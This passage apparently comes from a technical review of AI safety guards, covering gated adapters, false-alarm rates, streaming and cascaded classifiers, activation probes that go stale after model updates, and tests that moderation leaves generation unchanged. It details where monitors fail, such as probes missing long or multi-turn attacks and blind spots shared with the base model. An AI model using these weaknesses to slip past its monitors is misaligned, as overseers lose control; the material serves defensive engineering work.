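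A smooth gate varies the adapter's strength with the risk score. Suppose the base model refuses a harmless prompt with probability 2% and the adapter refuses it with probability 98%, and the first word of the reply determines whether it is a refusal. Under the mixing rule, the odds of a refusal are $49^{\,1-2\lambda}$. With a risk score of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.9$, the probability of a refusal rises from 2% to about 4%. It is 12.5% at $\lambda = 0.75$ and 50% at $\lambda = 0.5$. A hard gate would have left the probability at 2% for any risk score below a threshold of 0.5 and raised it to 98% for any score above.

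The smooth gate thus replaces a few severe errors with many slight ones. Greedy decoding narrows this difference because each token still switches abruptly. In this example, the first word changes from an answer to a refusal as $\lambda$ passes 0.5.

Partial steering can also protect too little. Without a gate, the correcting side network lowered Zephyr's StrongREJECT score by only 45% at $\lambda = 0.4$. With a smooth gate, a harmful prompt with an intermediate risk score might therefore still get a mostly harmful reply, whereas a hard gate with a low enough threshold would apply the adapter in full.

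*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that its method, which varies steering strength continuously, reduced toxic text more than CAST and AlphaSteer did and preserved more of the model's performance. The methods differ in more than the shape of the gate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of continuous strength.

Krishna and colleagues leave smooth gates to future work, but expect that they would make the system more robust to classifier errors and less modular. With a hard gate, a developer who replaces the classifier only has to set a new threshold. With a smooth gate, the adapter's strength depends on the exact value of every score, so a new classifier that ranks prompts in the same order but gives higher scores would make all the replies more cautious.

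The mixing rule allows any function of the score, so the operator could compromise by keeping $\lambda$ at exactly 1 for prompts that score below a low threshold and reducing it gradually above that. Most harmless prompts would then get the original text, and those just above the threshold would get only a slight push towards refusal.

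## Safe requests blocked by mistake

A gate can block good replies even when the base model's weights are frozen. If it blocks 15% of harmless requests, the assistant fails on those requests, however well the base model writes.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and blocks everything its guard flags. If the guard has a recall of 88% and a false positive rate of 15%, it blocks 88 harmful messages and 1,485 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only about 6% of the blocked messages are harmful. If the false positive rate falls to 0.1% and recall stays the same, it blocks about 10 safe messages, and about 90% of the blocked messages are harmful.

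LoRA-Guard measured the first pair of rates on the BeaverTails benchmark with its largest chat model, not on live traffic. Everyday messages about recipes and spreadsheets would probably cause fewer false alarms than the test items did.

An operator cannot get from the first case to the second just by raising the threshold. If the scores of harmful and safe messages follow bell curves of equal width, a guard with the first pair of rates would catch only about 19 of the 100 harmful messages at a false positive rate of 0.1%. To keep the recall at .88, the curves would have to be almost twice as far apart, which requires a better classifier.

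### Choosing a threshold

Operators often set a limit on false alarms first and then look for the highest recall within it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for two Anthropic classifiers, one that reads the prompt and one that reads the reply. They tried combinations of the two thresholds and kept the combination that caught the most jailbreak attempts within three limits. The false positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench. On single-turn WildChat queries, the rate itself could be at most 5%.

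Such limits hold only for the data the operator used to set them, because the false positive rate depends on which safe messages people send. Suppose a guard flags 9% of safe messages on sensitive subjects and 0.01% of all other safe messages. If 1% of the safe messages in the calibration data are sensitive, the overall rate is 0.1%. On a medical or legal service where 20% are sensitive, the same guard with the same threshold would flag 1.8%.

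Cunningham and colleagues set two classifier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Both rates were lower than on WildChat, by different amounts. However, the systems also guarded different Claude models and may have received different traffic.

Small test sets also leave the false positive rate uncertain. Even if a guard raises no false alarms on 3,000 safe items, the upper 95% confidence limit for its false positive rate is still about 0.1%. A few hundred safe items can show that a guard blocks far too much, but they cannot confirm a rate this low.

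### Many checks on one reply

Any guard that checks a reply repeatedly has the same problem as a classifier head that scores every token. If it wrongly flags a safe reply with probability $p$ at each check and its errors are independent, the reply passes all $n$ checks with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the probability of at least one false stop is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

To stop no more than 0.1% of safe 500-token replies with a check at every token, the guard could raise only one false alarm in about 500,000 checks. If it checked only at the ends of 25 sentences, it could raise one false alarm in about 25,000.

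In practice, errors are correlated because consecutive checks cover almost the same text. A reply about poisons in detective novels may cause errors throughout a paragraph, while a reply about gardening causes none. Whatever the correlation, the chance of a false stop lies between $p$, when all the checks on a reply err together, and $np$, when no two ever do. For $p=0.1\%$ and 500 tokens, the range is 0.1% to 50%, and independence gives the 39% calculated earlier for a classifier head. Finding where a guard falls in this range requires a test that counts stopped replies.

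Requiring two flags in a row helps much less when errors are correlated. With independent errors, it would reduce the share of safe replies stopped from 39% to about 0.05%. But if a false flag gives the next token a 50% chance of being flagged too, while the guard's average error rate remains 0.1%, a single-flag rule would stop about 22% of safe replies and the two-flag rule about 12%.

Cunningham and colleagues instead train a linear probe on the mean logit of the latest 16 tokens. If 15 tokens have a logit of −5 and one has a stray +3, the mean is −4.5, still far on the safe side. Much shorter and much longer windows did worse. During generation they use an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number.

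Training also weights the loss at each position by the exponential of its averaged logit, so the positions the probe most confidently flags as harmful count most. In a safe reply with 500 positions, where one has an averaged logit of +3 and the others have −5, the false alarm gets about 86% of the weight, compared with 0.2% if all positions counted equally. In a harmful reply, a harmless opening gets little weight, so the probe can score it as safe with little penalty.

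### Forecasting harm with StreamGuard

A guard that stops a reply only once it is clearly harmful often acts after the user has read the harmful part. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) train a separate guard model, StreamGuard, to estimate how harmful a partial reply is likely to become.

The training target for a partial reply is the average score that another guard gives to 16 completions of it, four from each of four language models. If 12 completions score 1 (harmful) and four score 0 (safe), the target is 0.75, even if the text so far contains nothing harmful. A harmless opening such as "The" gets a low target as long as most of its completions are safe.

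The timing test used 813 harmful replies in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm begins. A stop counts as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence. The false-alarm test used the safe replies in XSTest, which share much of their vocabulary with harmful requests. Both guards in the table have 8 billion parameters and stop a reply after two unsafe predictions in a row.

| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | Safe XSTest replies stopped |
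|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard missed fewer harmful replies without stopping more safe ones. The timing figures are of little use without the last column, because a guard that stopped every reply at its second token would count as on time for all 813 replies.

In an ablation, Kavumba and colleagues found that stopping harmful replies earlier also meant stopping more safe ones. When they used the highest of the 16 scores as the target instead of the average, the guard stopped 95.1% of the harmful replies on time but also stopped 6.8% of the safe ones. With the lowest score, it stopped only 82.5% of the harmful replies on time, and false alarms fell slightly, to 4.1%. The average is a reasonable compromise between the two.

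Forecasting can also stop a reply that would never have become harmful. The completions come from four Llama and Qwen models, and a base model with more safety training might have continued the same opening with a warning or a refusal. Kavumba and colleagues did not test how often this happens with a particular base model.

### Checking at sentence ends with SentGuard

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of checks by running them at the end of each sentence. Its guard, a separate 4-billion-parameter model, reads the prompt and the reply so far. The system holds each sentence back until the guard has passed it, while the base model writes the next one.

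Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful replies within the first two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe replies at some point. In its timing test, the average reply had 160 tokens in 16 pieces. If the 7.41% came from 16 independent checks, each would have a false positive rate of about 0.5%. Checking all 160 tokens at that rate would stop 54% of safe replies. Correlation between checks would make the real difference smaller.

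Each check takes 36 milliseconds. If the base model waited for every check, the average reply would take 576 milliseconds longer. When the checks run alongside generation, only the last one adds to the total, as long as the base model takes more than 36 milliseconds to write a sentence. These figures come from simulated replays and measure the delay at the end of the reply. The user also sees nothing until the first sentence is complete, which takes half a second for a ten-token sentence at 20 tokens per second.

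SentGuard's training data include partial replies, which helps it recognise harm early. On the WildGuardTest replies, training on complete replies alone reduced the share of harmful replies caught within two sentences from 88.73% to 61.27%. Yu and colleagues say the advantage isn't just the effect of a lower threshold for flagging text, because it persists later in the reply. But a lower threshold would also catch more harm at every point, and they give no false positive rates for this comparison.

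Their main results include the false positive rates of several recent guards and two general models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on the same data. The general models received no task-specific training. Each rate is the percentage of safe replies that the model flagged at any point.

| Guard | BeaverTails | Safe-RLHF | XSTest | WildGuardTest | StreamSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 7.9 | 15.2 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
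| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 10.8 | 15.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 14.0 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 7.9 | 45.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.9 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 59.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.4 | 12.3 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 27.1 |
| WildGuard-7B | 23.8 | 26.0 | 5.7 | 11.0 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.6 | 29.3 | 11.7 | 16.3 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.4 | 10.5 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 9.8 |

(SentGuard's figure for StreamSafe follows from its average over the five sets.)

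A guard's false alarm rate can be acceptable on one dataset but too high for use on another. Llama Guard 3 flagged 9.9% of the safe replies in BeaverTails and 59.4% of those in StreamSafe, which Yu and colleagues built to include the model's reasoning before its answer. SentGuard's low rate on StreamSafe is partly due to its training on the same kind of data. Every model flagged more than 10% of the safe replies in Safe-RLHF, so some of these false alarms may reflect a mismatch with the dataset's definition of harm.

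A more capable general model does not necessarily block fewer safe replies. GPT-5.5 flagged more safe replies than SentGuard on all five sets. On WildGuardTest, it also caught only 39.42% of harmful replies within two sentences, compared with 88.73% for SentGuard.

### Cascades

A cascade lets a low-compute classifier raise many false alarms without blocking many users. This first classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to block them. If the first flags 5% of safe exchanges and the second wrongly flags 2% of those, the cascade blocks 0.1% of safe exchanges.

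Recall multiplies in the same way. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 88%. Harmful exchanges that the first stage misses never reach the second, so the first stage needs a low threshold. In their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of their internal red-teaming examples.

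Let the cost of the second classifier be 1, the cost of the first $c$ and the share of traffic that reaches the second $e$. The average cost per exchange is then

$$c + e.$$

In the first cascade, both classifiers were separate language models. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used about 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic. The first stage accounted for 77% of that. Anthropic's later production system replaced the first model with a linear probe on the chat model's own hidden states. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055. This roughly matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

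The system refuses 0.05% of traffic, so the second stage lets through about 99% of the exchanges that the probe flags. If the probe blocked everything it flagged, the system would refuse about 110 times as much traffic.

For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final logit is 55% of the probe's plus 45% of the classifier's. Combining the two works because they tend to make different mistakes. On red-teaming data, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Both will still wrongly flag some of the same safe exchanges. A first-stage error therefore makes a second-stage error more likely, so multiplying two false positive rates from separate tests would underestimate the combined rate.

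### Constitutional Classifiers on real traffic

Sharma and colleagues wrote a constitution, a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and used a language model to generate synthetic prompts and replies from it. They trained their classifiers on these examples. The permitted kinds of content limit false alarms because they add examples of safe discussion of dangerous subjects to the training data.

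The prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then greatly expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and made the training data more varied. The improved method, using the same constitution as the prototype, refused about 1.74%.

The figures that Cunningham and colleagues quote for the earlier system come from a different version, which covered only chemical weapons. That version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the chat model. It also raised the share of jailbreak attempts blocked from 14% to more than 95%. Its narrower scope may explain part of the drop in refusals from 1.74%.

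The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which is only 19 of 5,000 conversations, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.55 points. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes this as an increase on harmless queries, but the sample was ordinary traffic, so a few of the 19 refusals may have been correct.

Constitutional Classifiers++ replaced the separate prompt and reply classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. This took 50% more computation, because the larger model that had checked only prompts now checked replies as well. The cascade and the probe then reduced the computation. Cunningham and colleagues compare the four stages of development, setting the computation of their own version of the older design at 100.

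| System | Relative computation | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two separate models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the older design in this table also added about 24% to the chat model's cost, the final system adds less than 1%.

In Cunningham and colleagues' table, the final system refused 0.05% of queries and their version of the older design refused 0.073%, a reduction of about a third. The final system refused somewhat more than the two systems before it, so the probe's clear benefit is the saving in computation. They also contrast the 0.05% with an earlier 0.38%, which suggests that refusals fell by almost 90%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 0.38% came from a different set of classifiers, with different thresholds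 and a different constitution, and counted conversations rather than queries.

These averages don't show which users are refused. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more on questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Suppose 2% of conversations concern chemistry and they account for half of the 0.38-point increase in refusals. About one chemistry conversation in ten would then end in an additional refusal, while most other users would never notice the filter.

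### Protection and usefulness across 22 guards

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested 22 guard configurations on five sets of mostly ordinary or harmless prompts and five sets of attacks. The guards were open models, commercial moderation services and general chat models with moderation instructions. The researchers work at Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the services tested.

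They report F1 scores, which make false alarms look less serious than they are. If a test set contains only harmless prompts, a guard with an F1 score of $F$ for recognising safe prompts blocks a share

$$\frac{2(1-F)}{2-F}$$

of them. Amazon's Bedrock service scored .112 on a public list of role-play instructions for chatbots, which means that it blocked about 94% of them. Microsoft's Azure service scored a perfect 1.000 on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, but only .010 on one of the attack sets, so it let nearly everything through.

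The trade-off is clearest in the chat models, because Kumar and colleagues changed only the instructions. They used a short instruction, a detailed policy, and a policy with step-by-step reasoning. The table converts their F1 scores into percentages. This conversion assumes that all the PHTest prompts were harmless and all the WildJailbreak prompts were harmful.

| Chat model | PHTest prompts blocked: short | Detailed | Reasoning | WildJailbreak attacks caught: short | Detailed | Reasoning |
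|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 69 | 83 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.1 | 8.2 | 30.4 | 64 | 76 | 81 |
| Mistral Large | 9.3 | 21.1 | 29.8 | 64 | 87 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.5 | 23.5 | 25.0 | 83 | 86 | 81 |

With the detailed policy, all four models caught more attacks but also blocked more harmless prompts. GPT-4o caught 14 points more attacks while its false alarms rose by 2.4 points, but Mistral's false alarms rose by almost 12 points. Adding reasoning increased false alarms again for every model, and only Gemini caught more of these attacks. Reasoning also slowed the verdict, from about one second with GPT-4o's short instruction to more than four. All four models are now old, and newer ones may reason about policies more accurately.

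Lowering a guard's threshold reduces risk but makes the guard less useful or less convenient. Kumar and colleagues conclude that any attempt to reduce the remaining risk must have this effect, but their own results contradict that as a general rule. Enkrypt's service scored higher than Guardrails AI's on all ten datasets and was several times faster. Enkrypt was testing its own product, but Anthropic's results also contradict the rule. Its improved classifiers refused 1.74% of traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype, and fewer attacks got past them.

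## How the separation breaks and how to test for it

A frozen base model writes the same text with or without moderation only if the deployed system matches the design. Merging an adapter, making a mistake in training or misconfiguring the server can change the text before any gate acts. The moderation path can also fail while the text stays intact. A classifier trained on one set of hidden states may later receive very different ones, and the system then misses more harm or blocks more safe requests.

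### Adapters merged into the weights

An operator who has merged a moderation adapter into the base model may not recover the original weights by subtracting the same update. Subtraction would restore them in exact arithmetic, but many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, which cannot represent most sums exactly.

Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.003 to a weight of 1.0 gives 1.003, which rounds back to 1.0, so the merge loses the update. Between 0.5 and 1, the spacing is about 0.0039. Subtracting 0.003 from 1.0 gives 0.997, which rounds to about 0.996, so the merge lowers the weight by about 0.004 instead of the adapter's 0.003.

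Many weights return to their original values. If the weight and the merged sum lie between the same two powers of two, the spacing is the same for both. Rounding then changes the merged sum by at most half a step, so subtracting the update gives a result within half a step of the original weight, which rounds back to that weight except in a tie. Errors can remain in weights at a power of two and in weights that the update pushes into a range with coarser spacing. For example, an update of 0.005 moves a weight of 0.001 to 0.006, where the spacing is about 0.00003. Subtracting the update can leave an error of 0.000015, or 1.5% of the weight.

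Errors this small seldom matter to a classifier. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) compared probes on models with the same adapters merged and unmerged. The median difference in AUC was zero, and only three comparisons showed a large drop in one version but not the other. The experiment did not compare generated text, where a tiny error can change a word if two tokens are almost equally likely.

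When this failure occurs, some replies differ from the original model's even though the adapter is supposed to be off. An operator can check for it by computing a checksum, a short code that depends on every bit, for each weight matrix before installing moderation and again on the running server. If any checksum differs, reloading the original file fixes the problem. Keeping LoRA-Guard's adapters unmerged prevents it.

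### Moderation gradients that reach the shared weights

Freezing the base model depends on a few lines of training code. The hidden states $h$ depend on the base weights $\theta$, so the moderation loss has a gradient with respect to them:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{mod}} = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_h L_{\text{mod}}.$$

The code has to stop this gradient at $h$ or leave $\theta$ out of the parameters that the optimiser updates. When the moderation path consists of adapters inside the model, only the second option works, because gradients must pass through the frozen layers to reach the earlier adapters.

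The separation can partly break in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, a developer may add a special token that starts a moderation check and train the embedding matrix to give the token a useful vector. Some models also use this matrix as their language-modelling head, so training it changes the logits for ordinary text.

Weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, can change the base model without any moderation gradient. Some optimisers skip a parameter that has no gradient but still apply decay to one whose gradient is zero. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, decay multiplies each weight by 0.99997 at every step, so weights stored at 32 bits would be 3% smaller after 1,000 steps.

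Measuring moderation accuracy will not reveal a leak, which may even improve accuracy by giving training more parameters to adjust. If a simple head does much better than expected, that is a reason to inspect the base weights.

Some researchers send such gradients into the generator on purpose. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains LoRA adapters in a language model by backpropagating through a probe's scores, to make the model's replies more harmless or honest. A penalty keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to the base model's on a fixed pool of answers. The paper reports a better balance of safety and usefulness than with preference training or steering. Gradients from a small probe can therefore change what a much larger model writes, and when they leak by accident, no penalty limits the change.

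Comparing checksums of the base weights from before and after training catches both leaks and weight decay. Checking for gradients on those weights during the first step catches a leak sooner but can miss decay.

### Heads that go stale when the base model changes

A classifier head learns to recognize harmful text from one model's hidden states. If the developer fine-tunes, quantizes or replaces that model, the hidden states change, but the head is still fitted to the old ones. Kavumba and colleagues cite this dependence on particular checkpoints as a reason to use a separate guard.

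Duan measured the effect with linear probes for harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, private information and refusal-related prompts. Duan trained the probes on hidden states from the original Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct models, then used them to score hidden states from updated versions. QLoRA, in the last row of the table, trains adapters on a model stored at 4 bits per weight.

| Update to the base model | Median change in AUC | Probes that lost at least .05 | Probes that fell below .70 |
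|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | −.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | −.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantized weights and activations | −.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, merged | −.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | −.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization did little damage, but fine-tuning often did a lot. The percentages cover many probes but few updates. The 240 QLoRA results, for example, come from only one adapter per model, tested with probes at six layers, on four tasks and with five random seeds. They do not show how often another developer's fine-tuning would make a head stale.

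Large drops were also more common on some tasks than others, affecting 57% of the results for private information, 36% for harmful prompts and 8% for refusal-related prompts. For harmful prompts, the median loss was only .024 in AUC but 10 points in recall at a 1% false positive rate. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models still represented the distinction, but in a slightly different direction.

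Other measurements also show that quantization usually has a mild effect. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that storing weights at 8 bits changed the AUC of a safety signal by less than .011 in every model it tested. At 4 bits the effect varied by model. The smallest Qwen model's AUC fell by .041, while two larger ones barely changed.

The evidence on fine-tuning is less consistent. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on only 256 refusal examples lowered the scores of ordinary probes on XSTest by 8.1 points. Duan's refusal-related probes, which also used XSTest, seldom lost that much. The "anchored" probes proposed in *Relative Representations* lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on average across the updates to the same model. These probes use relative representations, which describe a hidden state by its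 similarity to the states of reference texts. That similarity can stay nearly the same when an update moves all the states together.

Some heads still work after much larger changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took probes from four base models and applied them unchanged to reasoning models distilled from the same bases. AUC on XSTest changed by between −.011 and +.010 on the reasoning models, and by between −.006 and +.027 on instruction-tuned versions. The size of an update therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a head will still work.

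*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes a similar transfer for probes that predict whether a model will answer a task correctly. A probe from training step 200,000 still had an AUC of about .75 on the final checkpoint. That may be enough for monitoring a training run, but a moderation gate with that AUC would make too many mistakes.

### An unchanged AUC with fifteen times as many false alarms

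AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so an update that raises every score by the same amount leaves AUC unchanged but pushes more safe prompts over a fixed threshold.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how often this happens. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of safe prompts, then kept the probe and threshold unchanged while replacing the base model with an updated public version. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of their first nine comparisons. In another nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. The two groups used different kinds of updates and different prompt formats, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

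In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC changed by no more than .0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, and none of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria. If safe prompts' scores follow a bell curve, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations would cause this rise. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* may have a similar problem. Shire and Kim note that, on the distilled models, transferred probes of this kind flagged more harmless prompts that sound harmful, although their AUC held up.

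An operator can detect a change in the false positive rate without new labels by keeping the safe prompts used to set the threshold and scoring them again after each update. Shire and Kim estimated the new rate from the mean and spread of these scores. In their first group of updates, this check flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUC flagged only 2% of them. The check also cleared 90% of the remaining cases.

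The simplest repair is to move the threshold until it again flags 1% of the stored safe prompts. In Shire and Kim's first group, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. But with 1,000 stored prompts, a 1% rate depends on only ten flags, so it has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Resetting the threshold also does not restore lost recall, which an operator can measure only with labelled harmful prompts.

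Duan proposed another repair, which uses unlabelled text to learn a map from the updated model's hidden states back to the original ones. In a targeted test, it repaired all 111 stale probes, where a repair meant recovering at least half of the lost AUC. Shire and Kim found that such maps preserved AUC but often left the false positive rate far from its target, so an operator who uses one still has to reset the threshold. With one common type of map, the rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case they tested.

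### Text unlike the training data

A head can also fail on an unchanged base model when users' text differs from the head's training examples. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on the last hidden state of seven chat models. The safe examples came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections.

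The classifiers flagged between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two harmful collections that were not used to train them. One classifier, trained with ForbiddenQuestions on Llama-3.1-70B, flagged 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 5.4% of the safe prompts in Dolly, an instruction collection. Lowering the threshold is unlikely to fix this classifier, because it already flags safe prompts about ten times as often as harmful ones.

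To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues then trained new ones on several collections of harmful prompts. They rewrote the harmful test prompts with harmless content but the same sentence structure, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the classifiers had relied heavily on the form of the request. They also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain words such as "kill" in innocent contexts.

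When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models recognised at least 96.5% of the harmful prompts and 99.8% of the safe ones. The models could therefore tell the two apart, but the classifiers had learned an easier distinction that worked on their training data.

Wang and colleagues call this failure inherent to probing, which goes further than their evidence. They trained each classifier on one safe and one harmful collection, with at most 500 examples from each, so it could learn the difference in style between the two. Training on safe requests that look harmful and harmful requests in many styles would make such shortcuts less useful.

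Training on more datasets does not guarantee coverage, though. Wei and colleagues tested SIREN, the classifier that reads selected entries from all layers, on replies to the S-Eval prompts. Its F1 at the end of the reply was 92.2% when they trained it on data from the same collection, but 55.4% when they used the seven datasets from SIREN's own paper. Flagging every reply would have given 69.5%. An operator should therefore leave whole collections out of training and test on those, because shortcuts the head learns from a collection still work on a random split of it.

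### Short and long prompts in Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this problem by training probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. They used short prompts for training because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The long ordinary prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them code.

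The basic linear probe averages its score over all tokens. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores +10 and every other token scores −1. In a 200-token prompt the average is +4.5, well above a threshold of zero. With 900,000 other tokens, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful request.

Taking the highest score instead of the average prevents this dilution but gives harmless text many more chances to cause a false alarm. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues compute a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and take the highest one. A harmful passage can then stand out, but a single odd token has less influence.

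All figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better. The attention probes learn how much weight to give each token.

| Classifier | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 |
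| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 |
| Highest token scores, 20 heads | 1.12 | 82.14 | 9.51 | 0.0 | 20.85 |
| Highest ten-token window | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 |

The linear probe missed about one in seven short attacks and nearly every long one. The window probe caught most of the long attacks without training on long prompts, but it missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns, even though its training data included multi-turn examples. A better way of combining token scores therefore does not fix every kind of shift.

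A single average can hide these failures. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using an error measure that weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. On the test data, the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, yet its weighted error was 3.53%, lower than the 3.71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with instructions. Operators need separate results for different lengths, languages and types of conversation.

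The window probe's lead over the linear and plain attention probes is well supported. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points, and in resampling tests the window probe beat both in more than 99% of comparisons. The differences among the best probes were too uncertain to show which was best.

They also combined the window probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. The probe classifies prompts with high or low scores, and Flash classifies those with intermediate scores, about 8% of the total. The cascade had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were again wide. It will still miss an unfamiliar attack if the probe scores the prompt as clearly harmless, because Flash never sees it.

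### Blind spots that both paths share

The generation path and a read-only head both depend on the base model's representation of the text. If a harmful and a harmless prompt produce the same hidden states, the head must give them the same score, however it was trained. The base model's safety training may fail on the harmful prompt for the same reason.

This overlap weakens the combined protection. Suppose the base model answers 10% of harmful prompts and the head misses 10%. If the failures were independent, only 1% would get past both. But if the head misses 60% of the prompts that the base model answers, 6% get past both, even though the head's overall recall is still 90%. The useful measurement is therefore the head's recall on the harmful prompts that the base model answers.

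Asking the base model whether the missed prompts are harmful helps to locate the problem. If it recognises the harm, as it did in Wang and colleagues' test, a better head or better training data may be enough. This result is not conclusive, because answering the question takes extra computation, and the hidden states in an ordinary generation pass may never encode the answer. If the base model does not recognise the harm, a separate guard with different training is more likely to help than a second head on the same states. An independent check is also useful against people who deliberately try to evade moderation, because they can exploit a weakness that both paths share.

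### Comparing the text with moderation on and off

An equality test should compare the text before it reaches the gate, and the gate should record its decisions without acting on them. Otherwise a correctly blocked reply looks like damage to the base model.

The most sensitive test compares logits. The operator stores a set of conversations and has the model read exactly the same tokens three times: twice with the base model alone (runs A and B) and once with moderation attached (run M). If $z_v$ is the logit for vocabulary entry $v$, the difference between runs A and M at one position is

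$$D_{AM} = \max_v \left|z_v^A - z_v^M\right|.$$

The difference $D_{AB}$ between the two base runs shows how much the logits vary without moderation. If $D_{AM}$ is clearly larger than $D_{AB}$ across many positions, moderation is affecting generation.

The two base runs can differ because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers just above 256 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and the same happens when another 1 is added. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Graphics processors usually keep more digits while adding, so their errors are much smaller, but the order can still change the result.

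Serving software may also split sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same prompt can get slightly different logits when the server is busy. Moderation can change the batches just by adding work, so the operator should run the base model alone under a similar load. If the batches are fixed and the software always adds in the same order, the logits from all three runs should match bit for bit.

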